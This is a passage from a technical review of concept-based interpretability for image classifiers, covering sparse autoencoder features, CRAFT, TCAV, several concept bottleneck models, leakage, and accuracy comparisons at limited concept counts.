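A feature can be important for rebuilding the activation but irrelevant to the class. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, give the example of grass in a picture of a St Bernard. The network may well represent the grass, but if $w_c \cdot d_j$ is close to zero, the grass contributed almost nothing to the "St Bernard" score. They also proved that ranking features by the product of activation and weight is optimal at this layer, meaning that no other order of deleting features makes the score fall faster. Several general-purpose methods for measuring importance, such as deleting one feature at a time, are also optimal here. The proof covers only the score computed from the reconstruction, not the remainder.

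The length of the list depends on the SAE and the task. In the SAEs that De Santis and colleagues trained, about 8 features were active per image on average for birds, 17 for skin lesions and 39 for ImageNet. Across many images the list is far longer. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) used a dictionary of 32,000 features to examine linear layers trained on the image encoder DINOv2. The layers for classification used a larger share of the dictionary than those for outlining objects or estimating depth, probably because a classifier has many separate outputs.

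### Measuring what the reconstruction loses

The usual measure of explanation fidelity for an SAE is the recovered cross-entropy. The cross-entropy loss for one image is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class, so it is low when the classifier is confident and right. Writing $L(x)$ for the average loss with the original activations, $L(\hat{x})$ for the loss with the reconstructions and $L(0)$ for the loss with all activations set to zero, the measure is

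$$1 - \frac{L(\hat{x}) - L(x)}{L(0) - L(x)}$$

It equals 100% if the reconstructions do not worsen the classifier's performance and 0% if they worsen it as much as deleting the activations would. De Santis and colleagues recovered 89.5% for birds, 99.6% for skin lesions and 97.7% for ImageNet. They also discarded rarely active features, choosing the cut-off so that the measure fell by no more than about 1%.

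High percentages are easier to reach than they look, because the baseline is a classifier without any activations, which is useless. A uniform guess among 1,000 classes has a loss of 6.9. If the original loss were 0.9, recovering 97.7% would mean a loss of about 1.04, which lowers the typical probability of the correct class by about 13%. For the bird classifier, the reconstructions recovered 98.4% of the accuracy but 89.5% of the loss, so they seem to have preserved most of its decisions while lowering its confidence in them.

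The measure is an average, so it guarantees nothing about any one photograph. It also doesn't test the labels, since shuffling them among the features would leave it unchanged.

### Older ways to explain an existing classifier

TCAV and CRAFT, two methods that predate SAEs for image models, address the same question. TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) starts from a concept that a person chooses. To test whether a classifier uses stripes to recognise zebras, a researcher collects pictures of striped things and random pictures, then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets by their activations. The concept's direction is the vector at right angles to the boundary. TCAV then reports the share of zebra pictures for which moving the activation slightly in that direction raises the "zebra" score.

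The example pictures define what "striped" means. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), which introduced TCAV, emphasises that a researcher can choose them long after the classifier has been trained. But somebody has to think of the concept and find the pictures. TCAV is also of little use at a linear last layer, where a small step has the same effect for every image, so the reported share can only be 0% or 100%.

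CRAFT finds its concepts automatically. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, take the images that a classifier assigned to one class, cut them into crops and collect the activations of the crops in a matrix $A$. They then look for two smaller matrices without negative entries whose product approximates it:

$$A \approx U W^{\top}, \qquad U \ge 0,\; W \ge 0$$

Each column of $W$ is a concept direction, and each row of $U$ gives the amount of each concept in one crop. Since the entries of both matrices are non-negative, concepts can only add to one another, which tends to produce recognisable parts. For "chain saw", these parts included the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk.

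To find out which of these concepts matter, CRAFT repeatedly multiplies their amounts by random numbers between 0 and 1 and records how the class score varies. A concept's Sobol index is the share of that variation that involves the concept, alone or in combination with others. In the paper's best-known example, a classifier labelled an astronaut on the Moon a "shovel". CRAFT produces crops and heatmaps but no labels, so the researchers interpreted the crops themselves. They read the two most influential concepts as dirt and ski pants, which people wear when they clear snow. CRAFT also builds a separate set of concepts for each class, whereas a single SAE can serve all classes.

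Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, compared SAEs with two relatives of CRAFT's factorisation that accept negative activations. On DINOv2, with 2,000 dictionary vectors, a TopK SAE explained 90% of the variance in the activations, while the two factorisations explained 67% and 55%. But the factorisations found more consistent concepts from one training run to the next. When they retrained each method with a different random seed and matched the dictionary vectors of the two runs as well as possible, the average cosine similarity was above 0.92 for both factorisations and 0.54 for the TopK SAE. In one pair of runs, the second most important feature for "rabbit" in one run had no close counterpart in the other.

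This makes it hard to give a single set of reasons for a prediction, because two SAEs can both reconstruct the activation well yet divide the same class score into different terms, with each set adding up correctly. The researchers address this by building every dictionary vector from averages of real activations, with small deviations allowed. This raised the similarity between runs to 0.93 and barely affected reconstruction. Some of the gain may come from initialisation, since their published code starts the dictionary vectors at cluster centres of the data.

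They ran two further comparisons. In one, they pasted four objects into each image and checked whether a single feature could indicate each object's presence. TopK SAEs scored between 81% and 83%, about the same as the better of the two factorisations, and the modified SAEs scored about 95%. In the other, they looked for the dictionary vector closest to each class's weight vector in a classifier. For a ConvNeXt model, the average similarity was 0.17 with a standard SAE, whether it had 512 features or 32,000, and up to 0.56 with the modified one. They regard a high value as a sign that the SAE has found directions the classifier uses. It could equally be a drawback, because a feature that exactly matched the weights for "mallard" would only detect mallards.

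### Putting the SAE inside the classifier

In a standard network, the class score splits exactly into feature contributions only at a linear last layer. Later layers combine features from earlier ones in non-linear ways, so methods such as CRAFT have to estimate each feature's importance. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao et al., 2025) avoids the estimate by using a B-cos network, in which each layer multiplies its input by a matrix that depends on that input. For any one image, the whole network therefore amounts to a single matrix. *FaCT* inserts a TopK SAE between two layers and passes only its reconstruction to the rest of the network. The feature contributions then add up to the class score, with no constant or remainder. In one photograph of a school bus, an early-layer feature for yellow accounts for 4.3% of the score.

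The explanation is exact for the network with the SAE inserted, which differs slightly from the original classifier. Its accuracy on ImageNet was less than 3% lower. A contribution also no longer equals the drop in score from removing the feature, because removing a feature changes the matrix that multiplies the others. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues therefore tested the contributions by deleting features, starting with the largest contributor. The class score and the overall accuracy fell much faster than when they ranked the same features by Sobol indices or gradients. At one early layer, deleting a handful of features that contributed to every decision eliminated most of the accuracy.

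That test compares ways of ranking features, but it doesn't compare SAE features with CRAFT's concepts. They also report that the image regions that activate an SAE feature are more similar to one another, as measured with DINOv2, than the regions for a concept from earlier methods.

In one of their examples, the network classified a basketball picture as volleyball. Four features raised both the basketball and volleyball scores. The researchers describe these features as a ball, jerseys, a person with a shirt, and limbs. They also had CLIP-Dissect label the features and picked the best of its top three words for each, which gave "balls", "jerseys", "rugby" and "flexible". All four contributions are exact, but a reader who saw only the labels would conclude that the network had found signs of rugby in the picture.

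### DN-CBM: a new classifier on the features

The other methods in this section build a new classifier. In DN-CBM, Rao and colleagues keep CLIP's image encoder and the SAE as they are and train a linear layer that goes directly from the feature activations to the classes. Apart from a constant, the score is

$$s_c = \sum_j \omega_{cj}\, z_j$$

Training minimises the cross-entropy plus a penalty on the absolute size of the weights $\omega_{cj}$, which pushes most of them towards zero. The same labelled features were used for ImageNet, a dataset of scenes and two datasets of small everyday images. Only the linear layer had to be retrained for each.

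This formula has no remainder, because the new layer never receives anything the SAE missed. An explanation can therefore list everything that went into the new classifier's score, but it does not show how CLIP itself, or a linear probe on CLIP's activations, would have reached the same class.

In DN-CBM, a label describes a feature's dictionary vector, which is part of the decoder. The new classifier uses only the encoder, so it makes predictions without using the vector that the label describes.

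De Santis and colleagues listed the feature contributions for a wedding photograph that DN-CBM correctly classified as "bridegroom". They were 6.42 for "bridal", 2.05 for "couple", 1.12 for "bejing" [sic], 0.30 for "suits" and 0.17 for "parties". The other 4,091 features together added 0.10. Five features therefore account for almost all of the total, but the third largest is labelled with the name of a Chinese city, which has no obvious connection to the prediction.

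### M-CBM: a new detector for each label

De Santis and colleagues treat each label as a hypothesis and train a separate detector for the concept it names:

1. For each concept, they choose up to 500 images that activate the feature strongly and an equal number that don't activate it. Half of the second group are random and half resemble the first.
2. GPT-4.1 marks the concept as present or absent in each image. It receives 25 images at a time in a grid, along with a reference grid of the 25 images that activate the feature most.
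3. A new layer learns to predict these answers from the backbone's activations. It has one output per concept, and training skips any image that has no answer for that concept.
4. A sparse linear layer learns to predict the class from the outputs.

To check the answers, they had GPT-4.1 annotate bird photographs that humans had already annotated. It agreed with the humans 69.5% of the time with the reference grid and 65.9% without it. Annotating one image at a time raised agreement to 74.0%, but for ImageNet this would have raised the cost from $370 to $9,250. The human annotations are unreliable because a single non-expert judged each attribute, so the true quality of GPT-4.1's annotations may be higher.

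The reference grid could also mislead the annotator if its images share something other than the named concept. De Santis and colleagues tested this by replacing 5 of the 25 reference images with images of an unrelated concept. GPT-4.1 then wrongly marked the original concept as present in 23.2% of images that showed the unrelated one, compared with 19.8% of other images. They treat the difference as negligible because it was not statistically significant. But each of the 293 batches contained only one image of the unrelated concept, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

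A label in M-CBM therefore refers to whatever GPT-4.1 marked as present under that description, to the extent that the detector learned it. The finished model does not contain the SAE feature. On test images, detectors for bird concepts scored an image marked "present" higher than one marked "absent" about 90% of the time, and detectors for skin lesion concepts did so 81% of the time. GPT-4.1 also marked the test images, so the detectors could score well while repeating its mistakes.

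If the water feature had the label "duck", GPT-4.1 would mark the duck on the lawn as present and the empty lake as absent. The new detector would then learn something closer to ducks, which would make the label more accurate. But the explanation would no longer show that the original classifier relied on water, because "water" would not be on the concept list. The detector might still use water as a clue, since it reads the same backbone activations, in which ducks and water are correlated. De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that there is no systematic way to check this, and that the step from image to concept remains a black box.

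The model being explained is again a new classifier, with the same backbone as the original but a different last layer. De Santis and colleagues hope it can serve as an interpretable approximation of the original, but even equal accuracy would not show that both use the same evidence. For the wedding photograph, the largest contribution to "bridegroom" in M-CBM was 4.07, from "bride in white wedding dress holding bouquet". It is plausible that the original network also uses the bride to recognise the groom, but checking this would require examining its own features and weights.

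### PCBM-ReD: rebuilding the image from phrases

Gong and colleagues keep only the phrases that language models derived from the SAE features. PCBM-ReD picks a subset of them step by step. At each step it adds the phrase that most reduces the error in rebuilding a sample of CLIP image vectors, and it excludes phrases that are combinations of those already chosen. It then writes every image vector as a weighted sum of a few phrase vectors plus a remainder:

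$$x = \sum_j a_j\, t_j + \varepsilon$$

Here $t_j$ is CLIP's encoding of phrase $j$, and $a_j$ is its coefficient for this image. An algorithm called orthogonal matching pursuit finds the coefficients. It selects the phrase that best matches the part of the vector not yet accounted for, recalculates all the coefficients, and repeats this until it reaches a fixed number of phrases. PCBM-ReD drops $\varepsilon$ and trains a linear layer on what is left, so the class score becomes

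$$s_c = \sum_j a_j\,(w_c \cdot t_j) + b_c$$

This is the decomposition from the beginning of the section, with encoded phrases instead of dictionary vectors and without the remainder. In the example with the two ducks, "mallard" would now score 1.7, below "gadwall". Training can adjust the weights to compensate. The initial weights are a good starting point because they are CLIP's encodings of "This is a photo of" followed by the class name.

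In PCBM-ReD, the label is the phrase whose encoding supplies the direction, so there is no separate naming step that could go wrong. The coefficient is less certain. A large coefficient means that the phrase helped rebuild the vector from the phrases on the list, but the phrase may not be true of the picture. If the list has no phrase for water, the algorithm may use "webbed feet" to account for part of a pond. This is a realistic worry because the filter described earlier drops candidates with low scores. In Gong and colleagues' illustration of the method, "aquatic environment" scores only 3 out of 10, while "white bellies" scores 8.

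PCBM-ReD's classifier is a linear layer on simplified CLIP vectors, so it is closer to an ordinary linear probe than DN-CBM is. However, an explanation of its prediction still leaves out any use the probe would have made of $\varepsilon$.

### Models that begin with a list of words

Researchers usually compare these methods with CBMs whose concepts come from a list. In the label-free CBM (LF-CBM), Tuomas Oikarinen and colleagues ask a language model for concepts relevant to each class, then use CLIP to train a layer on the backbone so that each output tracks one concept. LaBo, by Yue Yang and colleagues, also takes its phrases from a language model, but it selects among them using the training classes and scores an image by its similarity to each phrase in CLIP's embedding space. Both methods start with the label, so one has to check whether each score tracks the concept it is named after.

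The language model lists concepts without information about what the backbone can detect, and its list may include non-visual concepts, like the foxglove's medicinal teas. For skin lesions, De Santis and colleagues found concepts such as "warm to the touch" and "medical report". LF-CBM misclassified one melanoma as a vascular lesion, mainly because of "NOT dryness or scaling" and "NOT hair follicles", where "NOT" marks a concept with a negative score. For the wedding photograph, its explanation included "waiting at the altar".

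VLG-CBM, by Divyansh Srivastava and colleagues, also uses concepts written by a language model, but checks them against the training images. Grounding DINO, an object detector that can search for any phrase, marks the images in which it finds each concept, and the concept layer learns from these marks. In the original version, the detector looks for a concept only in images of the classes for which the language model suggested it. De Santis and colleagues object that learning a concept marked only on images of one class is almost the same as learning the class, whatever the concept's name. They therefore compare M-CBM with a variant of VLG-CBM that searches every image for every concept. They estimate that this search would take 300 days on one graphics processor for ImageNet. The variant can also give odd reasons, such as "NOT large black spider", which was the third-largest contribution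 for the great grey shrike.

A fixed list of concepts may also leave out something the classifier needs. An earlier design, the post-hoc CBM by Mert Yuksekgonul and colleagues, can compensate with a direct connection from the image features to the classes. This restores accuracy but in effect keeps the remainder as one large unlabelled term. Res-CBM, by Chenming Shang and colleagues, tries to gradually replace that term with labelled scores by adding new concepts one at a time.

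A complete list of the concepts behind a prediction can be long. Concept bottleneck models usually limit how many concepts have a weight for each class, but different classes use different concepts. Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*, counted the concepts that affected the score of at least one class. For LF-CBM on ImageNet, the count was 4,238 of 4,521 per image. Their own model takes its concepts from the same kind of factorisation as CRAFT. It subtracts a learned threshold from each concept score and sets negative results to zero, which reduced the count to 21 of 3,000. Its concepts have numbers instead of labels, however, so someone still has to work out what each one represents, such as the blade of a saw for concept 1985.

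## Accuracy compared with concept bottleneck baselines

Papers that introduce an interpretable classifier usually compare its accuracy with that of other CBMs and an ordinary classifier. The results depend heavily on how many concepts each prediction may use. On ImageNet, DN-CBM comes within half a percentage point of a linear probe in one paper but trails an ordinary classifier by almost 30 points in another.

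### Without a limit on concepts

Rao and colleagues compared DN-CBM with CBMs that start from a list of words, using the same CLIP backbone for all of them. The rivals included CDM, by Konstantinos Panousis and colleagues, which learns to select a few of the listed concepts for each image. With CLIP's ResNet-50, the methods classified the following percentages of test images correctly:

| Method | ImageNet | Places365 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
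|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without training | 59.6 | 38.7 | 75.6 | 41.6 |
| LF-CBM | 67.5 | 49.0 | 86.4 | 65.1 |
| LaBo | 68.9 | – | 87.9 | 69.1 |
| CDM | 72.2 | 52.7 | 86.5 | 67.6 |
| DN-CBM | 72.9 | 53.5 | 87.6 | 67.5 |
| Linear probe | 73.3 | 53.4 | 88.7 | 70.3 |

DN-CBM did best on ImageNet and on Places365, a dataset of scenes, while LaBo did better on the two CIFAR datasets of small everyday pictures. Results were similar with the larger backbones. On ImageNet, DN-CBM reached 79.5% with ViT-B/16, against 80.2% for the probe, and 83.6% with ViT-L/14, slightly below LaBo's 84.0%. These results were good for 2024 because the other methods used concepts chosen for each dataset, whereas DN-CBM used one SAE for all four. Choosing a separate SAE for each dataset raised its ResNet-50 accuracy only slightly, to 73.2% on ImageNet and 69.2% on CIFAR-100.

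Rao and colleagues tuned these models for accuracy. They trained SAEs in three sizes with five sparsity penalty strengths, and for ResNet-50 they picked the SAE whose reconstructions CLIP classified most accurately. This SAE had the largest size and the weakest penalty. They also picked the final layers by accuracy, from a range that included layers with no sparsity penalty.

Such a model should come close to a linear probe in accuracy. Apart from constants, a probe's score for a reconstructed activation is the sum of $z_j\,(w_c \cdot d_j)$ over the features, so the new layer can copy the probe by giving feature $j$ the weight $w_c \cdot d_j$. If the SAE reconstructs the activations well, little accuracy is lost, regardless of how the features are labelled.

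Gong and colleagues tested PCBM-ReD on 11 datasets with CLIP's ViT-L/14. The table shows four of them and the average of all 11:

| Method | ImageNet | Aircraft | Birds (CUB) | Skin lesions | Average of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Res-CBM | 82.98 | 54.67 | 79.27 | 75.72 | 83.39 |
| LaBo | 83.97 | 61.42 | 81.90 | 81.39 | 85.72 |
| PCBM-ReD | 84.48 | 62.95 | 84.80 | 81.39 | 86.97 |
| Linear probe | 83.90 | 64.03 | 84.54 | 83.18 | 87.38 |

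On average, PCBM-ReD was only 0.41 points less accurate than the probe, and it was more accurate on ImageNet and CUB, the dataset of 200 bird species that Koh and colleagues used for the original CBM. Its lead on those two datasets would be odd if both models had used the same vectors, because PCBM-ReD discards part of them, but they used different ones. Gong and colleagues took the probe's figures from the LaBo paper, where the probe used CLIP's image vectors before their final projection into the space shared with text, while PCBM-ReD uses the projected vectors. The 0.41-point gap therefore doesn't cleanly measure how much accuracy is lost in the interpretable step.

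PCBM-ReD is meant to explain each image with a few key concepts, but the settings in the paper's appendix give every image at least 650 phrases with non-zero coefficients. The exact number depends on the reconstruction error. CLIP's ViT-L/14 encodes an image as 768 numbers, and PCBM-ReD excludes any phrase that is a combination of others, so its list cannot exceed 768 phrases. Each image therefore uses at least about 85% of the longest possible list.

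With 768 independent phrases, one could rebuild any vector of 768 numbers exactly, whatever the phrases meant. Using 650 allows slightly less freedom, but the rebuilt vectors seem almost equivalent to the originals. Gong and colleagues also classified images without training, by choosing the nearest class name, and the rebuilt vectors matched the accuracy of the originals to within 0.3 points on every dataset. This supports the fidelity of the full list of coefficients as an explanation, but it also makes the high accuracy little evidence about the phrases themselves. An explanation that shows only the top three leaves out at least 647 other contributions.

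The results with shorter lists are more informative. Averaged over CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CUB, accuracy nearly levelled off at 300 phrases and was still reasonable at 50. Phrases derived from SAE features gave better accuracy than phrases written by a language model from general knowledge or a core vocabulary from the dictionary database WordNet. The choice of phrases therefore matters to some extent, although Gong and colleagues did not test meaningless phrases.

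Methods without an SAE can also achieve this kind of result. Schrodi and colleagues, who find concepts by matrix factorisation, reached 79.03% on ImageNet with a newer ResNet-50, compared with 78.09% for LF-CBM and 80.9% for the original network. On CUB their lead over LF-CBM was only 0.2 points. They also found that accuracy rose with the number of available concepts, whichever method supplied them. A difference in accuracy between two CBMs could therefore come from a difference in how many concepts they have available.

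### Leakage

Mallards and gadwalls both have webbed feet, so knowing whether a bird has webbed feet cannot separate them. But most CBMs give the class layer a continuous score for each concept instead of a yes or no. If the "webbed feet" score is usually 0.9 for mallards and 0.8 for gadwalls, the class layer can tell the two ducks apart from that score alone. This is called leakage, because the score carries information about the class beyond whether the bird has webbed feet.

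*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines two forms of leakage using mutual information, written $I(A;B)$, which measures how much knowing $A$ reduces the uncertainty about $B$. Let $C_i$ be the true value of concept $i$, $\hat{C}_i$ the model's score for it, and $Y$ the class. Task leakage occurs when

$$I(\hat{C}_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$$

and inter-concept leakage when $I(\hat{C}_i; C_j) > I(C_i; C_j)$ for some other concept $j$. The second form would occur if the "webbed feet" score were higher for birds with green heads than the true relation between the two concepts justifies.

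Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026), in *CBM-Bench*, a set of tests for CBMs, turn task leakage into a number. For each concept they compute

$$\mathrm{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\; \frac{I(\hat{C}_i;Y)}{H(Y)} - \frac{I(C_i;Y)}{H(Y)}\right)$$

where $H(Y)$ is the total uncertainty about the class. Suppose there are four equally common species and two of them have webbed feet. Identifying the species takes two bits of information, and the true answer about the feet supplies one, or half. If the model's score identifies the species exactly, it supplies both bits, and the leakage is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

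Alshami and colleagues found more leakage in CBMs with continuous scores than in those restricted to yes or no, but the restricted models were often less accurate and harder to train. Their leakage measure requires the true value of every concept, so they applied it only to CBMs trained on human concept annotations. They tested DN-CBM with other measures.

Another way to check for leakage is to replace the concept scores with their true values, which should improve predictions if the class layer relies on the concepts themselves. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that this correction raised the accuracy of three kinds of CBM but sharply lowered that of LF-CBM. The paper's explanation is that LF-CBM's class layer uses class information in the continuous scores, and the true values do not contain that information.

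### How meaningless concepts can give high accuracy

If there are enough concepts, the class layer can recover the backbone's activations from their scores even when the concepts are meaningless. Suppose the backbone produces only two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and a good classifier would compute $3x_1 + x_2$ as the score for "mallard". A CBM has two concepts that have nothing to do with birds. Its score for "pizza" happens to be $x_1 + x_2$, and its score for "carpet" happens to be $x_1 - x_2$. The class layer can then compute

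$$2\,(x_1 + x_2) + (x_1 - x_2) = 3x_1 + x_2$$

and classify mallards exactly as well as the good classifier. An explanation would list "pizza" and "carpet" as the reasons.

Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, proved a general version. They considered a concept layer that multiplies $d$ backbone numbers by a random matrix to produce $k$ concept scores, and asked how closely a linear layer on those scores can copy a linear classifier with weights $w$ on the backbone itself. The expected squared error $E(k)$ satisfies

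$$E(k) \le \begin{cases} \lambda_{\max}\left(1 - \dfrac{k}{d}\right)\|w\|_2^2 & \text{if } k < d \\[4pt] 0 & \text{if } k \ge d \end{cases}$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the variance of the activations in the direction in which they vary most. The bound falls steadily as concepts are added and reaches zero when there are as many concepts as backbone numbers. At that point the random matrix can be inverted, so the class layer can undo it. The true error may be much smaller than the bound if the activations vary mainly in a few directions.

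Random phrases can also match meaningful ones in accuracy. A CLIP-based CBM scores an image by comparing its vector with the encoding of each phrase, and the encoding of a meaningless phrase is still a direction in the space. *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition* (2023) compared bird descriptions written by the language model GPT-3 with phrases of one to five random English words. The random phrases gave the same accuracy on CUB when 512 were used, but their accuracy dropped dramatically with 64.

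De Santis and colleagues cite earlier work in which random words did as well as real concepts when the list was about half as long as the backbone's output. The concept lists in use are often longer than that. On ImageNet, LF-CBM has about 4,500 concepts and M-CBM has 2,648, but the ResNet-50 they are built on outputs only 2,048 numbers. On CUB, M-CBM has 278 concepts, which is more than half of the 512 numbers its backbone outputs.

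### Limiting the number of concepts

Since random concepts need to be numerous, one remedy is to let each class use only a few. Srivastava and colleagues proposed the Number of Effective Concepts (NEC), the average number of concepts with a non-zero weight for a class. With $C$ classes, $K$ concepts and weights $\omega_{ck}$, it is

$$\mathrm{NEC} = \frac{1}{C} \sum_{c=1}^{C} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}\left[\omega_{ck} \ne 0\right]$$

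where the bracket counts as 1 if the weight is not zero and as 0 otherwise. To reach an NEC of 5, they first train the final layer with a penalty strong enough to remove almost every weight. They relax it until about five weights per class remain, then delete the smallest ones to hit the target exactly.

A short list of reasons can be misleading if the number of effective concepts (NEC) isn't limited. On CUB, Srivastava and colleagues kept only the five largest weights for each class. This changed 49% of LF-CBM's predictions and 81% of LaBo's, so concepts outside the top five had often decided the prediction. It changed only 0.12% of the predictions of their VLG-CBM, which they had trained with an NEC of 5.

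They also measured accuracy at an NEC of 5 and included a concept layer of random numbers as a control:

| Method at NEC 5 | CUB, ResNet-18 | CUB, CLIP | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random concept layer | 68.91 | 25.37 | 41.49 | 18.04 |
| LaBo | – | 41.97 | – | 24.27 |
| LF-CBM | 53.51 | 31.35 | 60.30 | 52.88 |
| VLG-CBM | 75.79 | 60.38 | 73.15 | 59.74 |

On ImageNet, the random layer did worse than the real concepts. But on CUB with a ResNet-18 backbone, it beat LF-CBM by 15 points. That backbone had already learned to classify these 200 species, so even a few random mixtures of its activations separate many of them. With CLIP's ResNet-50, which wasn't trained on these species, the random layer's accuracy fell to 25%. An NEC of 5 therefore doesn't guarantee that accuracy depends on what the concepts mean.

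A limit on NEC also restricts the vocabulary when there are few classes. With three classes, an NEC of 5 allows at most 15 concepts in the whole model. De Santis and colleagues point out that one class may need many concepts to cover its different appearances (a pineapple can be peeled or growing in a field), though a single picture needs only some of those concepts. They therefore introduced the Number of Contributing Concepts (NCC), which counts contributions to a score instead of weights.

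For image $i$, let $u_{ck}^{(i)}$ be the absolute value of concept $k$'s contribution to class $c$, which is its score times its weight. Sort these values from largest to smallest and write the $s$-th as $u_{c(s)}^{(i)}$. For a coverage level $\tau$ and $N$ images,

$$\mathrm{NCC}_\tau = \frac{1}{NC} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{c=1}^{C} \min\left\{ m : \sum_{s=1}^{m} u_{c(s)}^{(i)} \ge \tau \sum_{k=1}^{K} u_{ck}^{(i)} \right\}$$

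In the earlier mallard example, the contributions were 1.6 for "water", 0.3 for "green head" and −0.2 for "grass". Their absolute values add up to 2.1. "Water" alone covers 76% of that total, and adding "green head" brings the coverage to 90.5%. Two concepts are therefore enough for 90% coverage, but 95% requires all three.

De Santis and colleagues use 95%, which is fairly strict, but the missing 5% can still matter. In this example it would be 0.105, slightly more than the 0.1 by which "mallard" beat "gadwall". NCC is also an average over all images and all classes, including classes that are implausible for the image, so an individual prediction can need far more concepts than the average.

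At 100% coverage, NCC equals NEC as long as no concept score is exactly zero. That is safe to assume for the continuous scores of an ordinary CBM, but not for raw SAE activations, most of which are zero. The two limits gave similar results for M-CBM. On ImageNet it reached 71.23% at an NEC of 5 and 72.18% at an NCC of 5. The difference was larger for skin lesions, with 69.38% under the NEC limit and 72.75% under the NCC limit. That dataset has only seven classes, and the NCC limit let the model use 47 concepts instead of 29.

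### Random words at equal NCC

De Santis and colleagues tested on CUB whether limiting NCC stops a CBM from benefiting from meaningless concepts. They replaced every concept name with a random word after the prefix "bird", as in "bird pizza". The prefix made the annotating models more likely to mark some images as showing the concept. They then trained VLG-CBM and M-CBM on the resulting annotations.

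The original VLG-CBM came close to the ordinary classifier's accuracy at an NCC of only 1.5, even when random words replaced the real concepts. This is a failure for a model designed to control leakage with a low NEC. The theorem about random layers doesn't apply here, because VLG-CBM's annotations depend on the classes. The model runs its detector for each concept only on images of the classes assigned to that concept, so the concept layer can learn to recognise a species even when the concept has a random name such as "bird pizza".

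When the detector searched every image for every concept, accuracy fell for both kinds of words. Real words then gave slightly higher accuracy than random ones at a low NCC. At an NCC of 3 to 5, M-CBM was more accurate than both this version of VLG-CBM and the random-word controls. At an NCC of 10 or more, however, its accuracy was similar with real and random words.

Accuracy is therefore informative about M-CBM's concepts only at the low end of this range. Even there, the random-word models were far more accurate than chance, and De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that limiting NCC does not eliminate leakage. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about sparsity penalties in general. Stronger penalties usually reduced the accuracy of CBMs with random concepts, but could not prevent a class from using concepts that belong to other classes. The paper's solution is to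 arrange the decisions in a tree, with a separate set of concepts at each branching point.

### The comparison at equal NCC

De Santis and colleagues compared M-CBM with three rivals on CUB, ImageNet and ISIC2018, a collection of magnified photographs of skin lesions in seven classes. They left out the original VLG-CBM because its leakage makes it effectively a black box, and used the version that searches every image. The table shows accuracy at an NCC of 5 and, after the slash, the average over limits of 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30:

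| Method | CUB | ISIC2018 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DN-CBM, CLIP ResNet-50 | 38.21 / 48.98 | 35.38 / 54.61 | 46.71 / 57.24 |
| DN-CBM, CLIP ViT-B/16 | 48.12 / 66.19 | 43.92 / 56.08 | 60.23 / 69.98 |
| LF-CBM | 58.08 / 71.09 | 61.44 / 67.55 | 62.20 / 69.08 |
| VLG-CBM, every image searched | 69.12 / 72.25 | 64.55 / 72.61 | – |
| M-CBM | 73.70 / 74.18 | 72.75 / 75.51 | 72.18 / 73.64 |
| Ordinary classifier | 76.67 | 79.37 | 76.15 |

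M-CBM was the most accurate interpretable model in every column. At an NCC of 5, it was 4 points below the ordinary classifier on ImageNet, 3 points below on CUB and almost 7 below on ISIC2018. Some lesion types are much rarer than others, so De Santis and colleagues also calculated balanced accuracy, which weights every class equally. M-CBM's balanced accuracy was 70.14%, compared with 64.63% for VLG-CBM and 75.37% for the ordinary classifier.

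M-CBM's lead is largest at the tightest limit, an NCC of 5. On CUB, it was 15.6 points ahead of LF-CBM at that limit but only 3.1 points ahead on average over the six limits. M-CBM with random words catches up with the standard version at higher limits, so the results at an NCC of 5 are better evidence for the value of its concepts than the averages are.

M-CBM's figures are averages over three training runs, with standard deviations of at most 0.21 points. All three runs used the same annotations, so these deviations do not measure how much the result would change if GPT-4.1 labelled the features and annotated the images again.

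When InternVL3.5 replaced GPT-4.1 as the annotator, M-CBM had fewer and more generic labels, and its accuracy at an NCC of 5 fell to 71.40% on CUB, 67.33% on ISIC2018 and 56.76% on ImageNet. The ImageNet figure is lower than those of LF-CBM and of DN-CBM with ViT-B/16, which the GPT-4.1 version had beaten by 10 and 12 points. Both versions started from the same kind of SAE features, so a large part of the original lead on ImageNet must have come from the quality of the labels and annotations.

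De Santis and colleagues suggest that accuracy fell less on CUB and ISIC2018 than on ImageNet because the two smaller datasets may be more prone to leakage. Separating CUB's 200 classes or ISIC2018's 7 takes less information than separating ImageNet's 1,000, so poor annotations may reduce accuracy less. If this is right, high accuracy on CUB and ISIC2018 is weaker evidence that the concepts are good than high accuracy on ImageNet.

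VLG-CBM, the strongest baseline on the smaller datasets, has no ImageNet result because it would have needed an estimated 300 days of computing. Its detector accepts only 256 tokens of text at a time, so a long list of concepts requires several passes over every image. M-CBM needed only about two minutes of annotation per concept. On ImageNet, the largest dataset, M-CBM was therefore compared only with DN-CBM and LF-CBM.

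### Why the rank of DN-CBM changes

Rao and colleagues found DN-CBM more accurate than LF-CBM on all four of their datasets, but De Santis and colleagues, who limited concepts to an NCC of 5, found the opposite on all three of theirs. The limit on concepts accounts for much of the difference. On ImageNet with CLIP's ResNet-50, DN-CBM scored 72.9% without a limit, an average of 57.24% over limits of 5 to 30, and 46.71% at a limit of 5. On CUB, Gong and colleagues report 68.38% for DN-CBM without a limit, while De Santis and colleagues measured 38.21% at an NCC of 5.

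The limit seems to reduce DN-CBM's accuracy more than LF-CBM's. On ImageNet with the same CLIP backbone, LF-CBM fell from 67.5% without a limit to 52.88% at an NEC of 5, a loss of about 15 points compared with DN-CBM's 26. De Santis and colleagues suggest that a few general CLIP concepts may not be enough to identify a class. For example, one SAE feature may respond to beaks and another to grey things, and many such features would be needed to identify a great grey shrike. The weak sparsity penalty of Rao and colleagues' SAE may also spread each image over more features, which would reduce accuracy only when there is a limit.

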